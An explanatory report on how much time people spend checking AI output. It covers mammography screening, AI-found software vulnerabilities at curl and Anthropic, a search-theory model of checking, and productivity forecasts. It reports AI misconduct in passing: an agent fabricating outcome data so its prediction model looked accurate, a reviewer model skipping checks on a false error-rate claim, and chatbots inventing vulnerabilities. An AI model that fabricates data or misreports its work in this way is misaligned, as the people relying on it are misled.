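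Before they had the result, the researchers set a limit of 20% on how much higher the rate of interval cancers could be with AI than with two readers. The measured rate was 12% lower, at 1.55 per 1,000 women instead of 1.76, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met the limit but did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives an interval for the absolute difference that extends to 0.28 more cancers per 1,000. At that upper end, there would be about 15 extra interval cancers among the women screened with AI.

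At the software company that He and colleagues studied, nobody knew how many faults the missing reviews would have caught. In MASAI, researchers kept the full check for a randomly assigned group and followed both groups long enough to see what each group's screening had missed. They also needed a very large sample, because interval cancers are so rare that a few hundred clear results would have done little to justify checking less.

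ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the earlier scan. The rest were not visible or had not yet developed, but random assignment should have spread those cancers about evenly between the groups.

The extra detections are harder to interpret, because screening with AI found 76 more cancers but interval cancers fell by only 11. Many of the other extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Further screening rounds should help show how much women gained from the earlier diagnoses.

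The result also applies only to the procedure as a whole. Radiologists lost a second reader on most scans but gained the AI's marks, and the trial can't separate the two effects. It doesn't support removing the second reader without adding AI, or removing both radiologists. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

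The full results, which required following women for two years, appeared in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined, and they concern an older version of the AI system, 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given that score barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. An update could therefore send more of the detectable cancers to two readers without making interval cancers, which are the hardest to catch, any easier to find.

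## Security flaws found by AI and the people who must confirm and fix them

AI reduced the number of readings that radiologists had to do in the Swedish screening trial, but in software security it has given people more to check, because models now find flaws faster than people can confirm and repair them. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) published in 2026 by 13 November. The count covers those with an entry in CVE, a standard public register. The website CVE.ICU counted 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the flood to searches with AI.

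Microsoft's monthly security updates grew even faster. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Cisco's security researchers counted about 100 flaws a month before June, 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Microsoft fixed 1,250 in all of 2020, which was still its record year when Zero Day Initiative published *The October 2025 Security Update Review* (2025). The Stack's *Microsoft shatters Patch Tuesday record with nearly 1,000 fixes released* (2026) links the surge to the cybersecurity models that Anthropic and OpenAI released earlier in the year.

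### From a report to a released fix

Users are protected from a flaw only once they have a version of the software without it. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Daniel Stenberg describes the work this takes at curl, the free program for transferring data over the internet that he founded and leads, which has billions of installations. A team of seven experienced maintainers first checks whether the reported problem exists by questioning the reporter and running any code that reproduces it. They then decide whether an attacker could use it or whether it is an ordinary bug. If it is a vulnerability, they agree on a severity (low, medium, high or critical) and write a patch. After testing the patch and writing a public advisory, they usually publish both with the next scheduled release. Older versions need the fixes too. Stenberg wrote in his newsletter *Daniel's week* of 5 December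 2026 that, for the release due on 9 December, the project was adapting 43 patches to three older branches of the code.

AI now does much of the work of confirming and fixing security flaws. According to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), most reports come with code that reproduces the problem, which used to be a hard part of the reporter's job and now takes a prompt or two. AI also drafts patches, and tests can run automatically, but a person still has to approve the result. Anthropic requires human approval of every patch in its security product, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

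Judging severity is harder to hand over, because it depends on how people really use the software. One Friday in April, Stenberg confirmed a curl vulnerability and then decided it was just a bug, according to *Daniel's week* of 18 April 2026. Anthropic's Claude models agreed exactly with outside security firms on the severity of 88% of 1,868 flaws, but maintainers seem less likely to rate flaws as severe. In one analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic says this is because maintainers often apply project-specific rules that the model can't access.

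Stenberg (2026) says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. Most of the human time therefore goes into checking reports.

### Anthropic's 37,966 candidates

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and publishes a dashboard that tracks the progress of those findings (Anthropic, 2026). The dashboard excludes fixes that partners such as Microsoft make in their own products.

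| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Patrick Garrity, in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), thinks this looks like "a staggering failure". He counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger, the itemized list that accompanies the dashboard. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down the rest: Anthropic had reported 4,866 to maintainers, had yet to report 193, had marked 1,654 as duplicates and had withdrawn 419.

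Of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported, maintainers had fixed 629, or 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 629 includes every reported flaw with a published fix, and that only 217 of them had the status "fixed" in the ledger. A candidate is any crash or suspected flaw that a model produces, before anyone has looked at it. Dividing 217 by all 37,966 candidates gives 0.6%, but maintainers had never heard of most of those candidates.

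Even 12% is low, partly because of delays. At least half of the live entries had been added to the ledger since Garrity's previous count in early September, so many maintainers had had little time to respond. On its dashboard, Anthropic calls patches a "lagging indicator" because they take a long time to create, and says human review limits the pace. Neither Anthropic nor the outside firms had yet reported some of the flaws the firms had confirmed.

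Recent reports can't account for the whole backlog, though. In September the ledger already had nearly 2,300 live entries without a fix, and by November Anthropic had marked only 15 more findings as fixed. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still not public, and gave the maintainers another 30 days.

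False findings can't explain most of the missing fixes among the reports that the outside firms reviewed, because the firms rejected only about 6% of them. That figure doesn't cover the 3,225 reports sent without outside review. The firms also count a flaw as valid when the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for instance because hardly anyone could ever reach the faulty code, so a correct report may never lead to a patch.

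Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding of the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The rise in duplicates is therefore poor evidence for Garrity's interpretation that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's findings waited. It does mean that some maintainers probably received the same bug twice and had to work out that it was a repeat.

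To separate delay from poor quality, Anthropic could publish how many of the reports it sent in one month had been fixed, rejected or left unanswered by maintainers after 90 days. KIberblick offers a small comparison. It checks every finding from its own AI scanner before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 findings it reported to 15 projects. That is about eight findings per project, close to Anthropic's average of 7.5, so the number of reports per project doesn't explain the difference in fix rates. But KIberblick is describing its own product, and VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. KIberblick also doesn't give the severity of the flaws or how long maintainers had to fix them.

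### curl after the invented reports

From April 2019, curl paid people who found vulnerabilities in it, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). Chatbots then made it easy to write professional-looking reports of vulnerabilities that didn't exist. One report that Stenberg shows in his talk named a function that doesn't exist and a crash that never happened. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026, saying that rewards gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", as quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

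The invented reports soon became rare. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg dates the start of what he calls "high quality chaos" to about March. Ending the payments may have discouraged people who were guessing, but the models were also improving, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more.

The number of reports kept growing without the money. By May they were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes in *26th May 2026*. In October about ten a day arrived for several days, and Stenberg spent most of that week sorting, answering, fixing and dismissing them, he writes in *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026.

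Since 26 October, curl has handled reports of low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) concedes that each report still takes as much work as before, but hopes more people will share it. Volunteers, many of them using AI, have come forward with fixes, and Stenberg now spends more of his time reviewing their pull requests, according to *Daniel's week* of 21 November 2026.

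Curl also joined OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that sends projects findings no person has reviewed. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page recommends the service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. In *Daniel's week* of 14 November 2026, Stenberg explains that he thought joining might be useful because Anthropic had recently found a high-severity flaw in curl. On 5 November, curl received 45 reports in a single email.

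Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts. Five of the 45 findings were low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The last was wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described.

Ninety-one percent of the reports identified a real defect, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Garrity had questioned Anthropic's 94.2% rate of valid findings using an interim count, in which curl had decided that 19 of 34 reports were not vulnerabilities. Both sets of figures can be right, since a finding can be a real bug without being a security problem. Curl had also recently raised its threshold for what counts as a vulnerability, so the 11% is lower than it would have been earlier in the year.

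### Why better reports can mean more work

A false report costs the time needed to reject it. A true one costs the time needed to confirm it, fix it and release the fix:

maintainers' time = false reports × time to reject one + true reports × time to confirm, fix and release one

Suppose a project receives 100 reports, and its maintainers need one hour to reject a false report and six to deal with a true one. If 10 are true, they spend 90 hours on false reports and 60 on true ones, or 150 in total. If a better model raises the number of true reports to 90, they spend 10 hours on false reports and 540 on true ones, or 550 in total. The time per fixed defect falls from 15 hours to about 6, but the project gets that gain only if its maintainers have 550 hours available.

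Nobody has published such timings for curl, though Stenberg says that higher-quality reports take longer to assess. Of the 45 reports from Anthropic, 41 needed work, and 11 of those bugs were still open two weeks after the email. The suggested patches were sometimes almost exactly right, but more often a person had to read an overlong report and write the fix. In early December the same service reported another 25 findings, all rated low, and the team postponed them until after its release.

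Stenberg's talk includes an example from Contrast Security, which sells software-security tools. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including any fixes. The 30 minutes is an assumption, and is shorter than the hours or days Stenberg describes.

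People often advise Stenberg to ignore AI-written reports. He replies that ignoring a real vulnerability leaves users exposed, whoever or whatever found it. Some curl developers also sell support to customers who expect secure releases. Refusing to register minor vulnerabilities would not help either, because the reporter can appeal and somebody else will then issue the CVE entry.

Delays in fixing flaws are also becoming riskier. Anthropic says different models increasingly find the same bugs, so a flaw is less likely to stay private while maintainers work on it. From January 2027, it will normally give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a high- or critical-severity flaw, and 45 days for others. Anthropic admits this may put more pressure on maintainers, and says it will include a patch or other mitigation where possible and agree on a pace with them before sending large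 batches. The new deadlines don't apply to unreviewed findings like those from OSS Scanner.

### Few flaws are ever used in an attack

Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the share for flaws found by AI was 1% in July. By November, attackers had exploited two of the 442 CVEs that Garrity credits to Anthropic. At the general rate, they would have exploited about six, but a difference of four is too small to show much about how useful Anthropic's findings are.

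The number of findings is therefore a poor measure of how much safer people are. Fixing 40 bugs that no user has run into may prevent no attacks. But a single report can matter a great deal. According to *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, the curl project moved its October release forward by several weeks because of one serious flaw, and fixed 21 lesser ones at the same time.

The low share also understates the value of fixing flaws. Some went unexploited because people fixed them in time, and attackers have had little time to exploit the newest ones. When the number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays at 1.4%, the number exploited also doubles. Other counts show a smaller rise. Hinton reports that additions to the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities grew by 37% over a year in which published vulnerabilities grew by 105%. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's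 researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, a monthly rate about two thirds higher.

Maintainers could save most of their time if they knew in advance which flaws attackers would use. Severity is their best guide, but they can't rely on a report's severity rating until somebody has assessed the report.

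## Why checking costs more in some cases than in others

Curl's maintainers can spend hours confirming one reported flaw, while a programmer with good automated tests learns within seconds whether code works. Differences like this help explain why AI saves a lot of time in some studies and none in others.

| Case | Change in time | Change in quality | Who checked | Did researchers count escaped defects? |
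|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers, simple web server | −56% | Slightly more finished, possibly by chance | Automatic tests | No |
| Experienced developers, early 2025 | +19% | About the same | Developer, then project reviewers | No |
| Developers, late 2025 | −18% (returning), −4% (new), both uncertain | Unknown | Developer, then project reviewers | No |
| Consultants, product ideas | −25% | Higher grades | Consultant, with little reason to | No |
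| Consultants, misleading business case | −18% to −30% | 14 to 25 more wrong answers per 100 | Consultant | Yes |
| Professionals, short texts | −40% | Grades 18% higher | Writer, very little | No |
| Customer-support agents | −13% | About the same | Agent, then customer | Partly, as unresolved problems |
| Product managers and designers, Figma's design tool | −35% (managers), −8% to −17% (designers, uncertain) | Only participants' own ratings | Participant, then a moderator | No |
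| Physicians, treatment decisions | +17% | Better reasoning scores | Physician | No |
| Physicians, replies to patients | About 0 | Longer replies, accuracy unknown | Physician | No |
| Physicians, visit notes (UCLA) | −2% to −10% | Unknown | Physician | No |
| Radiologists, mammograms | 44% fewer readings | 29% more cancers found | One radiologist, or two for the riskiest scans | Yes, as interval cancers |
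| Experts reviewing GPT-5 drafts (calculated) | −11% to −72% | Unknown | Expert | No |

The table leaves out code review and security reports, where nobody timed the checking, and the office surveys, which rely on workers' own estimates.

Only two of these studies have a full count of the errors that mattered. AI led to more of these errors in the misleading business case, but there was no sign that it did so in breast screening. Some of the time savings in the other studies may have come with errors that nobody looked for.

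### What separates the gains from the losses

AI helped the least skilled workers most in customer support and in the trial of Figma's design tool, where product managers gained more than designers. The developers in METR's first trial knew their projects very well, and they were slower with AI. Experts have less time to save with an AI draft, but they are often better at finding its errors.

The amount of checking needed also depends on how easy errors are to notice. Tests reveal a faulty web server at once, but the wrong recommendations the consultants wrote with AI read better than the ones written without it. A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much checking its output needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of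 one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

The harm a missed error would do determines how much checking is worthwhile, and the person who would suffer that harm often isn't the one who decides how long to check. The consultants' mistakes would have hurt their clients, just as code authors who submit an agent's work unread burden their reviewers.

The cases differ in several of these respects at once, so the table can't show how much each one matters. A mathematical model can vary one while holding the rest fixed.

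### How long a sensible worker checks

Lijo presents such a model in a single-author preprint of October 2026. It builds on search theory, which B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s, and treats checking as a search for a fault that may not be there. It keeps the assumptions that a draft has at most one fault that matters and that repairs always work, and adds these:

- A fault that is still hidden is equally likely to turn up in every further minute of checking.
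- The worker decides in advance how long to check and reads the whole draft.
- The worker chooses the checking time that costs the fewest minutes in total, including any that somebody else loses to a missed error.
- The worker never mistakes sound work for a fault.

In Lijo's example, a fault takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 to repair, and costs 600 minutes if the worker misses it. The chance of finding a fault in V minutes is then:

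chance of finding it = 1 − e^(−V ÷ 5)

This gives 63% after 5 minutes and 86% after 10. The checker finds fewer faults in the second five minutes than in the first because most have already turned up.

Finding a fault saves 590 minutes (600 − 10). If a share q of drafts is faulty, checking finds a fault at an initial rate of q ÷ 5 per minute, so a minute of checking saves 590 × q ÷ 5 minutes. That is more than the minute it takes only if q is above a threshold:

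threshold = mean time to find a fault ÷ (cost of missing it − time to repair it) = 5 ÷ 590 = 0.85%

Below that error rate, checking costs more than it saves. Above it, the worker should continue until the chance that the draft contains an undiscovered fault has fallen to 0.85%:

checking time = 5 × ln(error rate ÷ 0.85%)

If 10% of drafts are faulty, this comes to 12.3 minutes. At 1%, it is 0.8 minutes, or about 50 seconds.

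### A better model saves time first

| Share of drafts that are faulty | Checking time | Escaped defects per 100 drafts | Total cost per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85 | 18.3 min |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85 | 5.9 min |
| 0.1% | None | 0.10 | 0.6 min |

The total includes checking, repairs and the later consequences of missed errors. When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the worker saves 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, but the finished work contains as many errors as before. The AI makes fewer errors, but the worker has less reason to check and so catches fewer of them, and in this calculation the two effects cancel exactly. Quality improves only once the error rate is below the threshold at which the worker stops checking.

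Making errors easier to find improves quality sooner. If finding an error took 2.5 minutes instead of 5, the threshold would fall to 0.42% and half as many errors would escape. At a 10% error rate, checking time would fall to 7.9 minutes. At a 1% error rate, it would rise from 0.8 to 2.1 minutes because a quicker search makes more checking worthwhile, but the combined loss from checking and missed errors would still fall. So a draft with sources or tests can be worth more than a slightly more accurate one without them.

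In the model, workers may also check too little when mistakes mostly take up other people's time. Suppose a missed error uses up 600 minutes, only 60 of them the worker's. A worker who considers only their own time then has a threshold of 10% (5 ÷ 50) and won't check drafts when 10% are faulty. The total time lost per draft rises from 18 minutes to 60, even though the worker has judged the AI's error rate correctly.

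Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which workers also choose whether to use AI. Small differences in how well workers can spot errors can move them abruptly from checking to not checking. A better AI can even lower the value of some workers' output to their employer, because it leads them to hand over work they should have done themselves or checked.

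### Trusting the AI too much

Over-trust has the same effect as low stakes. Suppose 10% of drafts are faulty but the worker believes that only 1% are. The worker then checks for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3. With fewer repairs as well, each draft takes about 12 minutes less. But 8.5 errors per hundred drafts now escape instead of 0.85, and they cost an extra 46 minutes per draft later. The net loss is 33.5 minutes:

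extra total time = mean time to find a fault × (m − 1 − ln m)

Here m is the factor by which the worker's estimate is too low, and the formula applies as long as the believed error rate is above the threshold. With m = 10, it gives 5 × 6.7 = 33.5 minutes. The break-even loss per error for the shorter check is about 160 minutes, far below the 600 minutes lost to an error in this example.

Overestimating the error rate tenfold loses much less time. The worker checks for 11.5 minutes longer than necessary but catches more errors, so the net loss is 7 minutes.

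People may trust AI too much. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) summarizes research showing that people overestimate what language models know and rely on AI more when its output takes more effort to check.

### How many clean checks it takes to stop

Nobody knows a model's error rate in advance, so a worker who wants to stop checking first needs evidence that it is below 0.85%. If the rate were exactly 0.85%, the chance of finding no faults in k drafts would be 0.9915^k, which is below 5% at k = 352. Lijo therefore says that 352 drafts of the same kind must all pass before the worker can stop with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the highest acceptable error rate gives approximately the number of drafts needed.

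These checks have to be thorough, because a quick look that finds nothing is weak evidence that there is no fault. At 20 minutes each, they would take 117 hours and still miss about 2% of the faults.

The standard is also strict, because a worker who stops checking a little too early loses almost no time. At an error rate of 1%, a worker loses 6.0 minutes per draft in total by never checking and 5.9 by checking for the ideal time. The danger is that the true rate is much higher. After 100 clean checks, it could still be nearly 3%, and at that rate a worker who stopped checking would lose about 6 minutes more per draft than one who checked for the ideal time.

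### Where the model breaks down

The exact results hold only if every minute of checking is equally likely to reveal a hidden fault. When Lijo let faults become easier or harder to find as the check goes on, checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of errors that escape changed as the AI improved. If the worker stops at the first fault, a better model leads to slightly worse work, with escaped defects rising from 0.60% to 0.77% to 0.84% as the error rate falls from 30% to 10% to 2%.

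The findings on over-trust depend less on assumptions about how people find faults. Lijo proves that, however long faults take to find, a worker who underestimates the error rate spends no more time checking and lets through at least as many errors as one who knows the rate. The size of the loss does depend on how people search, as does the 0.85% threshold. The rule of dividing 3 by the acceptable error rate is ordinary statistics and holds however people search.

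A bigger concern is that people may get worse at finding faults as faults become rarer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites research showing this for people who monitor for rare signals. Suppose the average time to find a fault doubled to 10 minutes when the share of faulty drafts fell from 10% to 2%. The threshold would then double to 1.7%. The share of drafts with an escaped defect would also double, even for a worker who checked for the ideal time.

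Some checks also have little chance of finding an error. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment in which 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but some of them checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. Spending more time on checks like that may not reduce errors at all.

### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

To test part of the model, Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check AI drafts of one-page briefs, each with nine figures about three companies. He planted a wrong figure in some of the drafts, and the reviewer could look up the correct figures one at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and an error that reached the client counted as 600 minutes. Looking up all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were faulty.

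When the reviewer's instructions gave the true error rate, it checked more as that rate rose, but it nearly always looked up either every figure or none. At 2%, it skipped the check in three quarters of reviews, and from 10% upwards it always looked up every figure. This differs from the gradual increase in Lijo's model.

In the test of over-trust, 30% of the drafts were faulty. When its instructions gave the true rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through in 40 briefs. When they put the rate at 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Based on the time values it had been given, it saved about 21 minutes for each brief but caused a later loss of 135 minutes.

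Adding a warning to the instructions barely helped. In another 40 reviews, the instructions again gave the rate as 3% but told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of those reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified but still didn't look anything up.

The test used one model and gives no direct evidence about people. Its instructions stated the costs, so the reviewer may just have done the arithmetic they called for. Lijo's planted errors may also have been easier to find than real ones, but he could not compare the two because the AI drafter made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. That record would have justified skipping the review, since about 67 checks without an error are enough to meet a 4.5% threshold.

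### How people adjust their checking

Experiments support the model's basic idea that people check more when errors have worse consequences for them and when errors are easier to see. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave 114 people hard mazes along with an AI's answers, some of them wrong. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Everyone worked at both rates, so the contrast may have made the higher one more motivating. In an earlier, smaller experiment, a blue highlight marked where the AI's path went through a wall, and the 15 people who saw it accepted none of the wrong answers.

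Paying people for accuracy doesn't always make them careful enough, though. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), the AI was usually wrong on the questions, and participants asked for its advice less often when correct answers earned money. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that payment raised accuracy from 9% to 16%, still well below the 27% that people achieved without AI.

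Shaw and Nave, two researchers at the Wharton School, gave 450 people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that confidently gave the wrong answer about half the time. Participants who consulted it rejected 20% of its wrong answers, compared with 42% among those who earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The paid group also accepted correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than more suspicious in general. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show whether the others had trusted the chatbot too much or cared too little. The same is unclear for the consultants.

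People can also trust AI too little. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements were true after seeing an AI's estimate of the probability. The estimates were well calibrated, so about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true were true. As the paper's model predicts, people spent less time when the estimate was more certain. They spent about 40% less time on a statement rated certain to be true than on one rated 50% likely, though statements with more certain estimates may also have been slightly easier.

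Yet when the AI put the probability below 33% or above 69%, participants would have been right more often if they had followed it. They mostly overrated their own judgement. These participants trusted AI too little, while Shaw and Nave's trusted it too much, perhaps partly because the first group saw a probability and the second saw a confident answer.

Expertise makes checking more effective, but experts still miss many errors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers short tasks and a coding agent whose code sometimes contained an error that the supplied tests didn't catch. The programmers knew the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed the error in 28 of 71 attempts. The success rate was 17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.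 Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when programmers fixed the error and 5.8 when they missed it. The longer time includes the repair, so checking accounts for only part of the gap. Most of those who missed an error didn't realize it, and in 79% of these cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing the agent fail made them more careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. With so few attempts, the size of that drop is very uncertain.

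Careful checking can also leave experts with less finished work. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals half an hour with an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left. Without human intervention, the agent made up that information from the same variables it then used for the prediction, so the model's impressive accuracy was meaningless.

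Two of the eight experts finished a working analysis with example results, compared with six of the twelve novices. The experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned what the agent did. Two experts and no novices noticed the circular reasoning. The experts' work scored 59% for validity, compared with 50% for the novices' work, but the study is too small for that difference to mean much. Participants who had trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in their results, but graders did not rate their work higher.

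## What checking time means for forecasts of automation

Forecasts of automation often start with the time AI saves on single tasks and scale it up to a job, a company or a whole economy. If the starting figure leaves out the time people spend checking the output, the forecast will also overstate the savings.

### From 80% per task to 1.8 points a year

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory, reports that the company's Claude models change the time for a task by about −80%. If the whole US economy adopted them over ten years, labour productivity would grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster, roughly double its recent rate. The calculation has four steps:

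1. Claude read 100,000 conversations from Anthropic's chat service. For each one, it estimated how long a competent professional would have needed without AI (about 90 minutes on average) and how long the user had spent with it.
2. Tamkin and McCrory matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US government database of what each occupation does. They measured each gain as the logarithm of the time without AI divided by the time with it, and entered zero for tasks that hardly appeared in the conversations.
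3. They weighted each task by its share of the occupation's working hours, which Claude also estimated, and by the occupation's share of all US wages.
4. They spread the total over ten years, assuming that the models would not improve.

METR condenses this into one line. People regularly use Claude for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and a task that takes 80% less time is five times as fast:

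0.11 × ln(5) = 0.177, or about 1.8% a year for ten years

Tamkin and McCrory say they can't account for time people spend outside the conversation, including time spent validating Claude's work. Their instructions asked Claude to allow for reviewing, but Claude could only estimate that time from a transcript, which doesn't show anyone comparing a draft with its sources. They also compared Claude's estimates with recorded times for 1,000 software tasks and found them only slightly less accurate than developers' own. But that comparison covers the time tasks take without AI. In METR's first trial and in the experiments by Yu and colleagues, people forecast the time without AI fairly well, and nearly all their errors were in forecasting the time with AI.

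A small amount of missing time changes the result a lot. The table applies METR's one-line version to 90-minute tasks that appear to take 18 minutes with AI, and adds the same number of missing minutes to each.

| Checking and rework left out | Change in time | Extra productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | −80% | 1.8 points |
| 9 minutes | −70% | 1.3 points |
| 18 minutes | −60% | 1.0 points |
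| 36 minutes | −40% | 0.6 points |

METR's own objection concerns which tasks people bring to Claude. One O*NET task covers preparing invoices, reports, memos and letters. Someone might ask Claude for a memo when the source material is ready to paste in, and write the others without it. If the suitable memos take up 2 of the 10 hours a week they spend on these documents, a fivefold speedup on those memos cuts the total to 8.4 hours, a 16% reduction. The estimate would apply the fivefold speedup to all 10 hours. People may also switch to the kinds of document that Claude does quickly, which raises the speed gain more than the value gain.

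### Adjusting for failed tasks

In its fourth Economic Index report, Anthropic responded to the criticism that workers have to validate what the AI produces. It multiplied each task's gain by the share of conversations in which Claude appeared to succeed. This lowered the estimated effect on growth from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2, or to 1.0 when Anthropic used data from businesses that run Claude through their own software.

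This adjusts for failure but adds no checking time. A success rate of two thirds turns the 18 minutes in the example into 31, because the adjustment shrinks the logarithm of the gain. If the worker instead had to redo the failed third by hand, as in the simplest GDPval calculation, the average would be 48 minutes (18 + 90 ÷ 3) and the effect on growth would be about 0.7 points. Even that assumes the worker needs no extra time to recognize a failure. Anthropic's version would be right if people knew in advance which parts of a task AI can do and used it only for those. Claude also judged which attempts succeeded, so an error that a user discovered the next day would probably count as a success.

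Other choices affect Anthropic's estimate as much. If the parts of a job depend on each other, the slow ones limit the overall gain. A teacher who plans lessons faster, for example, still spends as long in the classroom. With fairly strong dependence, the estimate falls to between 0.7 and 0.9 points, and adjusting for failures as well brings it to 0.8 for the chat service and 0.6 for business use. If workers can easily shift towards the tasks that AI speeds up most, the estimate rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 before adjusting for failures. Including tasks that rarely appear in the data would raise the original figure to about 5 points. Anthropic chose the cutoff that excludes these tasks because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8, so the second report does not independently confirm the first.

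### Which jobs count as exposed

Exposure indexes estimate how much of each job AI could speed up. The usual test, from a 2023 index by Eloundou and colleagues, is whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes at equivalent quality. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses this test.

Taken literally, this test includes checking, because a faster draft with more errors isn't equivalent in quality. Suppose a report takes 60 minutes to write by hand, while instructing the AI and getting a draft takes 5. The report passes the test if checking and repairs take 20 minutes, but fails if they take 30. But nobody times the work either way. GPT-4 rated the tasks for the 2023 index without having to give reasons, and researchers still use those ratings in 2026.

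Mouchel and colleagues' method is more likely to account for checking time. Seven AI models rate each of 18,796 occupation-task pairs. Each model has to split the task into parts and base its rating on the part that takes the most time. Their input also includes how much the occupation depends on accuracy and how much responsibility it carries for other people's safety. A model that lists verification as one of the parts could conclude that it prevents the task's time from halving. That conclusion would still rest on the model's judgement of how long checking would take. One version of the index adjusts the ratings to match how people use Claude, but usage data don't show how long anyone spent checking.

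Halving the time is a demanding standard, and of the trials compared earlier, only the one with the simple web server met it. The others don't prove the ratings wrong, because many used older models or measured average use, including by people who seldom opened the tool. But they suggest that a high exposure score is poor evidence of a halved workload today.

The number of exposed workers also depends on how much credit is given to tasks whose time AI could halve only with additional software. Mouchel and colleagues' usage-adjusted index counts fewer exposed workers than the 2023 index if these tasks get half credit, and more if they get none. They say no data can settle how much credit is right.

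### Half the tasks, but not half the labour

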